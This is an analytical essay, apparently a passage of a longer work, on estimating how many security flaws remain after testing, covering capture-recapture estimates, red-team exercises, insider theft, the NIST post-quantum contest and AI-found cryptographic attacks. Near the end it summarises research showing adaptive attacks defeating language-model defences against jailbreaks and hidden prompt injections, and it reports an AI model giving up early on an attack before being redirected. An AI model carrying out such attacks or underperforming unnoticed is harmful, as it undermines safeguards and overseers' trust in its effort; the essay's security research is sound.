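Tester A found 12 flaws and tester B found 10, including 4 that both found, so the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 4 = 30. Together they found 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 flaws, so about 12 remain undiscovered. A found 40% of the estimated total, and B found a third.

Applying the formula to the figures from Finifter and Wagner gives 71 × 39 / 19 ≈ 146 flaws. Since they knew of 91, about 55 were still undiscovered. But 18 of the 19 shared flaws were in one of the nine programs, which had no protection against malicious scripts that users typed into it. For that program the estimate is 35 flaws, of which 33 were known. For the other eight together it is 41 × 18 / 1 = 738, of which 58 were known. One more shared flaw would have halved the 738, so that estimate is very imprecise, but it still suggests that the 58 known flaws were far from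 all of them.

#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that finding one flaw is as hard as finding another. In practice, some flaws are easy and nearly every tester finds them. Suppose a system has 20 easy flaws, each of which a tester has an 80% chance of finding, and 80 hard ones, each with a 5% chance. On average, each tester will find 16 easy flaws and 4 hard ones. The two lists will share about 13 flaws, nearly all of them easy, so the estimated total is

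20 × 20 / 13 ≈ 31

The testers know of 27, so the owner concludes that about four flaws remain. In fact 73 do.

To see why this happens, let a and b be the chances that A and B find a particular flaw, and let N be the true number of flaws. A finds about N × mean(a), B finds about N × mean(b), and both find about N × mean(ab). The estimate therefore comes to

N × mean(a) × mean(b) / mean(ab)

This equals N only if mean(ab) equals mean(a) × mean(b). When the same flaws are easy for both testers, mean(ab) is larger than mean(a) × mean(b) and the estimate is too low. When each tester specialises in flaws the other tends to miss, mean(ab) is smaller and the estimate is too high.

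Both errors appear in the OpenMRS results. Scripted manual testing found 37 flaws and exploratory manual testing found 185. The published counts imply that 24 of these were found by both, which gives an estimated total of 37 × 185 / 24, or about 285. That estimate is too low, since the scanners found 822 flaws that the other methods missed, and the more severe flaws alone numbered 329. The people attacking the running system tended to find the same flaws. More than half of the students' findings were places where an attacker could plant a malicious script, and the students found these quickly.

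The two scanners, by contrast, found 598 and 235 flaws and had only 10 in common, which gives an estimate of about 14,000 flaws in total. That is probably much too high, because the scanners looked for different kinds of mistake. For example, one found 58 flaws that let an attacker insert commands or scripts, and the other found none.

A company using the method should therefore hire two teams that will each look for any kind of flaw, and keep them from sharing their findings. It should still treat the result as a minimum, because both teams will probably find the easy flaws first. The company could instead plant flaws in a copy of the system and see what share the testers find, but planted flaws may be easier to find than those that experienced programmers overlooked.

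### How often separate parties find the same flaw

In Anderson's example of Paddy the attacker and Brian the defender, each bug takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. Brian tests for 10 million hours a year, so he has only about a 1% chance each year of finding the bug that Paddy uses. Anderson writes that Brian will find it after ten years, but on these figures he would have only a 9.5% chance by then and would need about 69 years to have an even chance.

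If real software were like this, separate parties would rarely find the same flaw. The best evidence on whether they do comes from two 2017 studies. In one, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, examined about 200 "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers did not yet know about. RAND's announcement, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), put the chance that someone else would find a given flaw at about 5.7% a year. Flashpoint quotes the same announcement as saying that an average of 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure.

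If every flaw had a 5.7% chance of discovery each year, the average time to discovery would be about 17 years, not 6.9. One possible explanation for the difference is again that some flaws are much easier to find than others. Other people soon discover the easy ones, so a collection built up over several years will consist mostly of hard ones, and its yearly rate of discovery will be lower than that of new flaws.

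The second study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), found more overlap. In its records of more than 2,600 flaws, more than one party had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for flaws in Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for those in its Android phone software. A version published three months earlier gave higher figures. Naked Security reported that it covered over 4,300 flaws and put rediscovery within a year at 15% to 20%. The revision shows how much the result depends on which records researchers count.

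All these rates are well above the 1% in Anderson's example, so different testers overlap more than he assumed, but the rates are still low enough to support his main point. Suppose an attacker knows three flaws, and others have a 12.7% chance of finding each one. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that others find all three is only 0.2%. Even if they do, the attacker loses access only when the maker fixes the flaws and the defender installs the fixes.

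The two studies' results may differ partly because they looked at different kinds of flaw. The RAND flaws had stayed private for a while and may have been unusually hard to find, whereas public records include many that several people could have come across in the same month. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the original disclosure. Perhaps several people had started using the same new tool or had read about a similar flaw elsewhere.

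Researchers also disagree about what low overlap implies. *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, a joint 2017 presentation by Ablon, Herr and colleagues, offers two explanations. Flaws may be so plentiful that two people seldom pick the same one, or so hard to find that few people find any. Repairing a flaw does more good when flaws are rare, because an attacker has fewer others to use, but finding a rare, well-hidden flaw takes a lot of testing. When a strong team tests a system and finds nothing, that makes it less likely that the system has plentiful flaws, but does little to rule out ones that are hard to find.

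Repeatedly testing the same system also brings diminishing returns. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites an argument by Brady and colleagues that in large systems this happens soon after testers have removed the most obvious bugs. If a second test finds far fewer flaws than the first, that doesn't necessarily mean few are left. The first test may have removed the easy flaws and left most of the hard ones, as in the example with 20 easy flaws and 80 hard ones.

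### Exercises against whole organisations

The studies so far concern software, but attackers can also use stolen passwords, careless settings and mistakes by staff. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sends red teams against whole organisations, and it has published accounts of a few of these exercises without naming the organisations.

In 2022, a CISA team attacked a large critical infrastructure operator at the operator's request. The team got into the network, moved between sites and reached computers next to some of the most sensitive systems. CISA considered the organisation's security mature, yet its staff never noticed the intrusion, even when the team deliberately tried to trigger a response. Multifactor authentication kept the team out of one sensitive system. The team had a workable plan for getting into another but ran out of time. A report that recorded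 only that both systems had survived would have left out this difference.

The following year, CISA attacked a federal agency without warning its security staff and went undetected for about five months. The team got into one part of the network through a publicly known flaw the agency had not fixed, and into another part with phishing emails. The agency's defenders had relied too heavily on lists of known signs of intrusion, which do little to catch an intruder who leaves none of those signs.

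In a test that CISA reported in November 2024, its team entered another critical infrastructure organisation through a web shell, a small program for controlling a server remotely, left over from an earlier security assessment. Staff saw some early signs of the intrusion but didn't act on them promptly, and the team took full control of the organisation's main Windows network. The organisation's security staff had previously identified a weakness that its leaders chose not to prioritise. CISA concluded that the leaders had misjudged both how likely an attacker was to exploit it and how much damage this would do.

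These leaders had judged the risk before the exercise and were wrong, though they had not stated a probability that anyone could score. More searching would not have corrected the error, because their own staff had already told them about the weakness. Three exercises are too few to show how often red teams succeed or go unnoticed, especially since CISA chooses which ones to publish and has little reason to publish an uneventful one.

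### What AI changes

AI models can now do much of the searching that used to require a skilled person. A competition held by DARPA, the US military's research agency, provides one of the clearest measurements of how much they find, because the organisers planted the flaws and so knew the total. In the final, in August 2025, the competitors' automated systems together found 86% of the planted flaws, compared with 37% in the semifinal a year earlier. They also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. AI models have improved considerably since then, so the best systems of late 2026 would probably find more.

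Suppose AI lets the two testers with 80 hours do the equivalent of 8,000 hours of searching. By the earlier formula, their chance of missing a flaw that takes 1,000 hours to find falls from 92% to 0.03%, and they will almost certainly find all ten. Their chance of missing one of Anderson's billion-hour bugs is still over 99.999%. A defender who uses the best tools can therefore expect to find most of the moderately hard flaws. A clean result becomes better evidence that few of those remain, but it is still poor evidence about the hardest ones.

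AI gives attackers the same help. An attacker with only 20 hours used to have an 18% chance of finding at least one of the ten flaws, but with the same hundredfold increase, success is practically certain. Systems that nobody has tested with AI are therefore in much more danger than before, including many with a clean report from a few years ago. Such reports also go out of date faster now, because a new model may find flaws that the previous one missed, even if the software has not changed.

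If attackers and defenders use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, so rediscovery should become more common than it was in 2017. That favours whoever searches first. A software maker that runs a new model on its own code before the model's public release may remove many of the flaws that attackers would have found with it. But two runs of one model are likely to miss the same hard flaws, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that they had found everything, and the two-tester estimate would be too low. Two models from different companies, or a model and a human team, would give a better estimate.

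Defenders also have to check whether a reported flaw is real and how much it matters. The security consultancy SRLabs argues that AI-generated vulnerability reports shift the bottleneck from discovering flaws to verifying them. It also argues that security depends on whether an attacker can reach a flaw and what damage it would do, not on the number of reports. Older automated tools can also create a lot of verification work. One of the attack tools that Elder and colleagues used on OpenMRS produced 2,862 alerts, of which 2,597 were false. At ten minutes per alert, one person would need about twelve weeks to check them all.

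AI can also help check reported flaws, for instance by building a working attack to show that a flaw is real. But an attacker can discard any report that doesn't quickly lead to a working attack, while a careful defender has to investigate the doubtful reports too, fix the flaws that matter and persuade customers to install the fixes. If attackers and defenders become equally good at finding flaws, the time defenders need for this work may decide which side benefits more.

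## Whether inside knowledge makes defenders' own tests strict

An owner who doubts a short outside test can ask her own staff to attack the system. They already have the source code, the design documents and working accounts, so they don't have to spend their first week finding out how the system fits together. If they fail to break in, the owner may argue as follows:

1. People who know the system from the inside tried to break in.
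2. They had every advantage an outsider has, and more.
3. They failed.
4. So outsiders will fail too.

This argument is strong if the staff searched thoroughly and had every advantage. If a locksmith with a safe's blueprints can't open it, a burglar with the same tools and no blueprints probably can't either. But people who test their own computer system usually lack some advantages that real attackers have.

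### What inside testers lack

People with inside knowledge can still miss many of the flaws that outsiders find. Finifter had the source code of the nine websites but missed about half of the flaws that an automated tool found without it. The comparison is imperfect because the insider was a person and the outsider was a program.

Insiders can also be wrong about their own system. Experts and test officials told GAO that American weapons programmes had generally not understood all the ways information flows in and out of their systems. Several programme officials thought weapons were safer than other systems, noting that they typically had no direct internet connection. But an attacker may be able to get in through a radio or radar receiver. Staff who think a system is isolated won't look for a way in from outside, however much access they have.

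Rules also limit which attacks testers can try. One weapon used its contractor's corporate network, which the test team was not allowed to attack. Another team could not use classified networks. A company's own testers normally can't bribe a colleague or break into a supplier. They may also be programmers with other work to do and little experience of attacking systems.

Even a test that is stricter than any single attack can miss what many weaker attacks find. Suppose that inside testers have a 90% chance of finding a certain flaw and that each outside attacker has only a 5% chance. If the insiders miss it and 30 outsiders try independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

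1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The true figure may be lower, because the insiders' failure suggests that the flaw is harder to find than it seemed. Still, the claim that outsiders will fail is true only if every one of them fails, and a popular target has many attackers.

### The dispute over testers' access

When inside testers break in, a defender can dismiss the result by saying that only someone with inside knowledge could have done it. Some officials in charge of American weapons made this objection to GAO. Officials from one programme said the testers had more information and access than an adversary would have. Officials from another complained that the testers had asked for design details, and said a test was unrealistic if it relied on the programme office to identify problem areas.

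Test organisations and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect American ones, rejected these complaints. They said that real adversaries don't face the testers' limits on time and money, and that inside information helps a test team imitate a moderate or advanced attacker. GAO adds that such attackers may use espionage to learn about a system in detail before attacking.

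The disagreement is partly about how many hours of work inside information can replace. One weapons test ended early, after the team had spent only 41 hours with the system. A team of the same size working full time for a year would have about 2,000 hours, so inside information would have to make each hour about 49 times as productive to close the gap. It might do that for a team that would otherwise spend weeks mapping the system, but probably not for every kind of flaw. If it didn't, the testers were still weaker than an attacker with a year, and the officials should have taken the break-ins seriously. A failed break-in is less reassuring for the same reason.

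A good way to measure the value of access would be to randomly assign equally skilled teams to attack the same system for the same time, some with the source code or a working account and some without. With less effort, an owner can examine a particular break-in and ask what inside information the testers used and whether an outsider could have obtained it. In several of the weapons tests, the teams got past security controls with default passwords and other material that anyone could find on the internet.

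A manager who accepts clean results and explains away bad ones isn't learning from her tests. Suppose she thinks there is an 80% chance that her system would resist outsiders, and that her own testers are as likely to break in as not. If their failure would raise her estimate to 90%, their success must lower it to 70%, because her estimate today has to be the average of the ones she expects to hold afterwards:

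0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

If a defender would still be 80% confident that her system resists attack after a test break-in, because "only we know that", then a failed attempt should leave her at 80% too. She can guard against counting only the favorable result by writing down before the test how each result would change her estimate.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The reply "only we know that" depends on the knowledge staying secret. In his 1883 work on military ciphers, Kerckhoffs advised armies not to count on this. He required that a cipher system cause no trouble if the enemy obtained it, and that its users be able to change the key whenever they liked. An army can't keep a design secret for long when thousands of soldiers use it, and replacing the design everywhere may take years, while a key can be replaced overnight.

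The American mathematician Claude Shannon formalized this advice in his 1949 paper on secrecy systems by assuming that the enemy knows the system. Shannon's enemy knows every transformation the cipher can apply to a message and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon called the assumption pessimistic and therefore safe. He also thought it realistic in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to find out the system.

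By this standard, the officials who objected that testers had asked about the design had a weak case, because a weapon should withstand an enemy who knows its design. The complaint about access is more reasonable. If testers needed a password from the programme office, their success is evidence only that the weapon is vulnerable to attackers who could get such a password some other way.

Weapons are also much harder to change than keys. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install software patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some weapons must return to particular locations to be patched. An enemy who stole such a weapon's design and found a flaw in it might be able to use that flaw for a long time.

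Outside cryptography, few systems divide so neatly into design and key. A network plan or a list of administrators is not quite either. An owner deciding how far to rely on keeping such a thing secret can ask how many people know it and how quickly she could change it. A password that two people know and change every week is a real secret, but a network plan that forty contractors have received over ten years probably isn't.

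### When openness helps both sides equally

Defenders can assume that attackers will learn a design without publishing it themselves. Many programmers who publish their source code argue that this makes it safer because users can find and fix its flaws, while companies that keep theirs secret reply that publication helps attackers. Anderson, in *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, thought both sides had framed the question wrongly. He showed that, under common assumptions, making flaws easier or harder to find helps or hinders attackers and defenders equally.

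The result comes from models of how software becomes more reliable. Testers find and repair the easy flaws first, so after t hours of testing, another hour turns up only about K/t new flaws, where K is a constant for that program. Suppose the defenders test for 10,000 hours and an attacker then searches for 100. The attacker can expect to find about

100 × K / 10,000 = 0.01K

flaws. Now suppose that the source code is public from the start and makes everyone's hour as productive as ten hours without it. The defenders have in effect tested for 100,000 hours and the attacker for 1,000, so the attacker can expect to find

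1,000 × K / 100,000 = 0.01K

The attacker searches ten times as effectively, but the program has had ten times as much effective testing, so its remaining flaws turn up at a tenth of the rate.

Anderson (2005), in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, recalls that this caused consternation because some people took him to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones, although he had proved something narrower. According to the summary of *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, the model may help people identify cases where something gives one side an advantage.

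One such case is when the flaws don't follow the K/t pattern. In Anderson's example of Paddy the attacker and Brian the defender, all the bugs are equally hard to find. If each becomes ten times easier to find, the number that Paddy finds and Brian misses rises from about 1 to about 9, because Brian is still far from finding them all.

More commonly, a company's testers have the source code whether or not it is public. If the code stays secret, the testers' 10,000 hours still count as 100,000, but the attacker's 100 hours count only as 100, so he can expect to find 0.001K flaws. Publishing the code would multiply that by ten, unless volunteers also searched it and reported any flaws they found. They would have to spend about 90,000 hours, nine times the testers' own total, to cancel the attacker's gain.

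The model also assumes that defenders repair what they find. In one of the tests GAO reviewed, the team exploited ten flaws that earlier assessments had identified. More testing, by insiders or anyone else, would not have helped that programme much.

A company that tests with its source code and keeps the code secret gains an advantage, but it can lose much of that advantage as soon as an employee leaves with a copy.

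### Breaches and thefts by insiders

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecommunications company's yearly study of data breaches, found that employees and other insiders played a part in 12% of breaches, down from 18% the year before. That figure includes honest mistakes, such as misconfiguring a server. "Privilege misuse", the abuse of legitimate access, comes closer to deliberate wrongdoing. It accounted for 3% of breaches, compared with 7% in the 2025 edition and 8% in 2024, according to the study's executive summary, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026).

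These low percentages are a poor reason to ignore insiders. Insiders' share of breaches falls whenever other kinds of breach become more common, even if employees behave the same. A small leak also counts the same as a large one, and Verizon notes that a malicious employee occasionally does as much damage as an outside attacker, or more. Employees who take a company's private data are often among the hardest to catch, so the count probably misses some of them.

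Verizon also classifies breaches by who was behind them, so a criminal who logs in with an employee's stolen password counts as an external attacker, even though he has the employee's access. Some of the 88% of breaches it attributes to outsiders are therefore evidence of what people can do with an insider's access.

#### The theft of Google's AI secrets

Linwei Ding's case shows how much an ordinary employee can take. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and his job gave him access to confidential information about the computers it uses to train large AI models. According to trial evidence described in the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he copied more than two thousand pages to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying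 Google's technology.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that he would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge upheld the trade-secret convictions. Ding's sentence is one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

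Google had software to stop confidential data from leaving its network, but the original indictment alleged that Ding evaded it, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. He doesn't seem to have been especially skilled. The judge's ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet the copying went on for about a year at one of the world's richest technology companies. Google could have run a perfect test of whether outsiders could reach those files and still learned nothing about the risk from insiders.

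Much of what Ding took described how Google's chips, networks and software work, and an owner should expect that kind of knowledge to leak eventually. The case therefore supports Kerckhoffs's advice, though one case can't show how often such thefts happen or succeed.

### How outsiders get an insider's help

One weapon in GAO's audit kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or visitors who could physically reach it. Even an owner who worries only about strangers on the internet has reason to care about this weakness, because strangers can recruit insiders, hire them away or take over their accounts.

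Recruitment can look like an ordinary job offer. Prosecutors said Ding began stealing while a young Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. American companies make similar accusations against one another. *Apple and OpenAI Accuse Each Other of Stealing Trade Secrets* (Shultz, 2026) quotes Apple's allegation that OpenAI recruited people from Apple and "extracted their knowledge" of Apple's confidential information. Apple later alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used such information when they left for OpenAI, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

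OpenAI has countersued, arguing that Apple's policies and products set traps that let Apple accuse departing staff of theft. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI says ex-employee took device files before returning to Apple*, reports that OpenAI also accuses a former employee of sending more than 100 files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and pitching the device to Apple. These allegations are mostly about products rather than security, but an engineer who can take device plans to a new employer could also take network plans.

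Employees can also enter places they aren't allowed to be. The Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced that prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 over a hidden recording device. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) reports allegations that the device was in an executive conference room he had no authority to enter, and that OpenAI staff found it about two days after it was installed. No court has found him guilty. If the allegations are true, his job got him into the building, and OpenAI's rules about who could use the room did not keep him out.

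Hackers can get in without an employee's consent. In the 2014 attack on the Office of Personnel Management, which handles the US government's staff records, they logged in with a contractor's credentials and installed a back door. They were in the agency's networks for at least 14 months, according to GAO, and took security-clearance information on 21 million people. Clearance investigations cover debts, relationships and foreign contacts, so the stolen files could help a spy agency decide whom to bribe or threaten.

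In one dataset that Verizon examined, 37% of organisations had an administrator's account on a cloud service with multifactor authentication switched off. A stolen password alone might have given an outsider an administrator's powers on those services.

The danger grows with the number of people who have access. Suppose that 1,000 employees could steal a certain file, and that each has a 0.1% chance in a year of helping an attacker or losing control of an account. If these chances are independent, the attackers will get at least one insider's access with probability

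1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Suppose also that they succeed 2% of the time without an insider's access and, if that fails, 90% of the time with it. Their overall chance of stealing the file is then

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.63 × 0.9 ≈ 58%

If only 50 employees have access, it is about 6%. An owner who considered only direct attacks from outside would have estimated 2% in both cases. A security claim that excludes insiders is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people have access and how hard it would be to recruit or hack one of them. The AI company Anthropic's security claim excludes some insiders.

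## How designers' claims for ciphers and machine-learning defences have held up

Designers of ciphers and machine-learning defences usually publish an exact security claim with each design, and anyone may attack it. Researchers can then take every design entered in one contest, or a batch of papers from the same conferences, and count how many held and how many failed. The attackers also know the design, as Kerckhoffs recommended, so a designer can't excuse a failure by saying the attackers knew too much. Most claims about company networks are hard to score because they are vague, private, or come to light only when something has gone badly wrong.

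### Sixty-nine proposals for new ciphers

A large enough quantum computer could break much of the cryptography that protects the internet. In 2016 NIST invited cryptographers to propose replacements, and the following year it posted 69 complete submissions. Most were for encryption, and the rest were for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether it has been altered.

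Breaking a submission had to take at least as much computation as finding a key of AES-128, a widely used standard cipher, by trying one key after another. NIST estimated that this search takes about 2¹⁴³ elementary computing steps, roughly a 1 followed by 43 zeros. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) followed the submissions until November 2023 and counted one as broken if a published attack on the smallest version its designers proposed clearly needed less computation than the minimum. If the amount was unclear, he counted the submission as unbroken.

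| Group | Submissions | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All first-round submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Unbroken at the end of the first round | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| Unbroken, and chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| Unbroken, but not chosen | 20 | 2 | 10% |

Some submissions count as broken even though no one could exploit them in practice. EMBLEM counts because the best attack takes at most about 1/128 of the minimum amount of computation, which is still far more than any computer could manage. But 20 of the 33 were vulnerable to practical attacks, most of which researchers had demonstrated. They could forge signatures for the signature scheme WalnutDSA in under a second. *Crypto horror stories* (Bernstein and Lange, 2020) counts eight submissions that researchers had attacked by the end of 2017, some within days.

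The designers didn't have to give probabilities, but presumably most of them expected to pass. If each had put the chance at 90%, their Brier score by November 2023 would have been

(33 × 0.9² + 36 × 0.1²) / 69 ≈ 0.39

which is much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50%.

Surviving the first round was evidence in a submission's favour. Researchers broke 21 of the 69 submissions (30%) in that round, which lasted about a year, and a quarter of the remaining 48 over nearly five more years, or about 6% a year. Researchers tend to break the weakest designs first. Even so, a person who had given each of the 48 survivors a 90% chance of staying unbroken would have scored 0.21, only a little better than someone who knew nothing.

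NIST's own selection seems to have added less. Its experts chose 28 unbroken submissions for the second round, with security as the official first priority. These later failed more often than the ones the experts passed over. Bernstein, a sharp critic of how NIST ran the contest, calculates that random selection would have had less than a 1% chance of doing so badly. He suggests NIST may have favoured fast designs that were also weaker, or that its choices may have attracted more attackers.

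His calculation treats the failures as independent, which he acknowledges they weren't. Four of the ten broken selections relied on related mathematics and were broken together, and one attack broke another two. If we count each of those groups as a single design, 6 of 24 selections failed, compared with 2 of the 20 designs that NIST passed over. That difference could easily be due to chance, and it still gives no sign that the experts could tell which of the unbroken designs were safer.

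### SIKE and HAWK

One of the ten, an encryption scheme called SIKE, went unbroken for more than four years. During the first round, a reviewer gave reasons to think that attacks would be harder than its designers estimated. In 2022 NIST selected SIKE for the contest's fourth round, and a few weeks later two groups independently published fast attacks. Bernstein reports that one of them took about ten minutes on a single processor core. Follow-up work recovered a secret from a larger version in 11 seconds.

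SIKE's designers seem to have been cautious about the attacks they knew of, but that didn't help against an attack nobody had published. Using longer keys for safety would have helped little, since the larger version was broken in seconds.

HAWK is a signature scheme that its designers entered in a later NIST contest. Experts reviewed it over two years and two rounds of the contest without finding a serious weakness. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) then described an attack that halves HAWK's effective key size. An unreleased AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, found the attack in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

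The smallest version of HAWK should have taken about 2⁶⁴ steps to break, but the attack reduced this to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but HAWK would now need keys twice as long to provide the security its designers promised, which would remove much of the reason for choosing it. Anthropic has published code that runs the attack, so others can check the result.

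Two copies of the model explored the key idea, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. Human reviewers may also have had the idea and dropped it. Two years without a successful attack can't show whether they did, or how hard they tried.

### Designs that have lasted

AES has survived far longer. NIST adopted it in 2001, and few ciphers have received as much scrutiny. AES-128 encrypts a message in ten rounds, and cryptographers routinely attack versions with fewer rounds to see how close they can get to breaking the full cipher. Mythos sped up the best attack of its kind on seven rounds by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack still requires the victim to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, which is impossible in practice, and the full cipher remains unbroken.

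We learn more from attacks on weakened versions of a cipher than from knowing only that the full version is unbroken, because these attacks show how much safety margin is left. That margin can shrink quickly. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed about 2⁸⁶ steps until Mythos found one that takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The full version of LEA is also unbroken, but its safety margin is smaller than it was a year ago.

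Cryptography that has survived for decades may still have undiscovered weaknesses. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms and said there was no immediate threat to the public. They also said that the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The affected systems therefore already had these weaknesses when their designers published them.

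Outsiders have been guessing which systems these are. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who thinks that common elliptic-curve methods are probably broken or much weaker than people believed, and that RSA, an older method, might be adequate for now. That fits the official guidance. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that it suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap but does not identify any particular algorithm as weak. If Valsorda is right, cryptographers missed a flaw despite studying elliptic curves for decades.

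#### How hard did the attackers try?

The public seldom learns how much effort went into a failed attack. Mythos found nothing in its first runs on AES, but only because it had concluded that improving on earlier attacks was impossible and hardly tried. A summary saying "an advanced AI attacked AES and failed" would have been true but very weak evidence that AES is secure. The researcher then told the model to look for new ideas, and within about a week it had its improved attack.

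In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, asked for better reporting of such failures. The panel was examining results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the replacements that NIST eventually standardised. Anthropic had found a new quantum attack on one family of lattices. Against the current standards, the attack would take vastly more computation than older attacks that are already far from feasible. NIST (2026) also said that it remained confident in its standards, but NIST chose them, so the outside panel's agreement counts for more.

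Anthropic found no better attack on another family, unstructured lattices. The CIRG panel took this, together with some supporting theory, as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure. It urged AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each. Readers could then use a failed attack to lower their estimate of the risk by a definite amount, as they can with an 80-hour penetration test.

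### Defences for machine-learning systems

An image classifier is a program that names what a picture shows. An attacker can often make it give the wrong answer by changing the picture so slightly that a person wouldn't notice. Researchers have proposed many defences, and they usually report a defence's robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the classifier still gets right after an attacker has altered them within a stated limit. Other researchers can then repeat the measurement with their own attacks.

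Researchers began systematically re-testing published machine-learning defences in the late 2010s, and most of the designers' claims did not hold up. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) re-examined nine defences from a leading conference and defeated six completely and one partly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed all thirteen of the more recent defences they tested. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) examined another nine and found that every original paper had overstated its defence's accuracy.

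Researchers may choose to attack defences that look weak, and they have less to publish if they fail to break one, so these counts could exaggerate the failure rate. This bias is less likely to affect the thirteen defences, because Tramèr and colleagues did not select them according to whether the attacks worked. If the thirteen were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 79% of similar defences would have failed. They weren't quite random, because the team also wanted a variety of approaches.

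In the more recent case, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined twelve published defences for language models against users who talk a model into breaking its rules and third parties who hide instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. The paper's own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. These were research defences, so judging the safeguards on commercial models requires separate evidence.

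#### Why the designers' own tests were too easy

Most of these designers had tested their work, so their mistakes were probably honest. A common one was to rely on well-known attacks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that those attacks were developed against earlier defences, so they may fail against a new one even if it is weak. It tells designers to ask what attack could defeat their defence, and then to try it. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a study of Google's Gemini models, still found that many academic evaluations relied on attacks that took no account of the defence.

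The designers of the thirteen defences had followed the advice and tried attacks tailored to their own work, but they still missed attacks that outsiders found, as Schneier's law would predict.

The outsiders were also unusually skilled. Nicholas Carlini, for instance, worked on both the 2020 and the 2025 re-examinations. An average attacker might not have done as well, but the designers had generally claimed that their defences would resist any attacker who stayed within the stated limits, so one successful attack within those limits was enough to refute the claim.

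In 2025 Nasr and colleagues thought that human experts were still better than automated attacks and often succeeded where those had failed. The attack on HAWK nine months later suggests that this advantage may not last. If designers can run a persistent, inventive automated attacker for $100,000, or much less as prices fall, they will have less excuse for publishing a defence tested only against attacks they thought of themselves.

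Readers of these papers should have given the reported figures little weight until capable outsiders had tried to break the defences. Two of the nine defences in the 2018 study withstood attack, and readers learned more about those two from that result than from their designers' measurements. But few defences get anything close to the years of attention that AES has had.

### How far company networks resemble these designs

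These results don't give a failure rate for company networks. NIST asked for new mathematics in its contest, and researchers earn credit for novelty, whereas a sensible company uses a cipher that others have already attacked for years. The designers were also claiming much more. A submission failed if an attack took fewer than 2¹⁴³ steps, even if no computer on Earth could carry it out, while a furniture shop may only need to keep out ordinary criminals.

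A network's defenders can also respond to an attack, since an intruder may set off an alarm. Someone who has a cipher's description can work on breaking it for years without being noticed.

A network is harder to judge than a cipher in other ways. Specialists can study every line of a cipher's description, which may fill only a few pages, but a network contains thousands of machines and accounts. An attacker can also bribe or trick the people who use the network, and outsiders can't legally test it without permission. The designers of SIKE and HAWK had much simpler systems to judge and still missed their main weaknesses, so a security team shouldn't be very sure that it has thought of every way an attacker could get in.

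A cipher's past resistance to attack also remains valid evidence of its strength, because the cipher does not change. A network that withstood a serious attack two years ago has since changed its software, its suppliers and some of its staff, so much of the evidence from that attack is out of date.

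## What AI companies claim about their security and what has happened since

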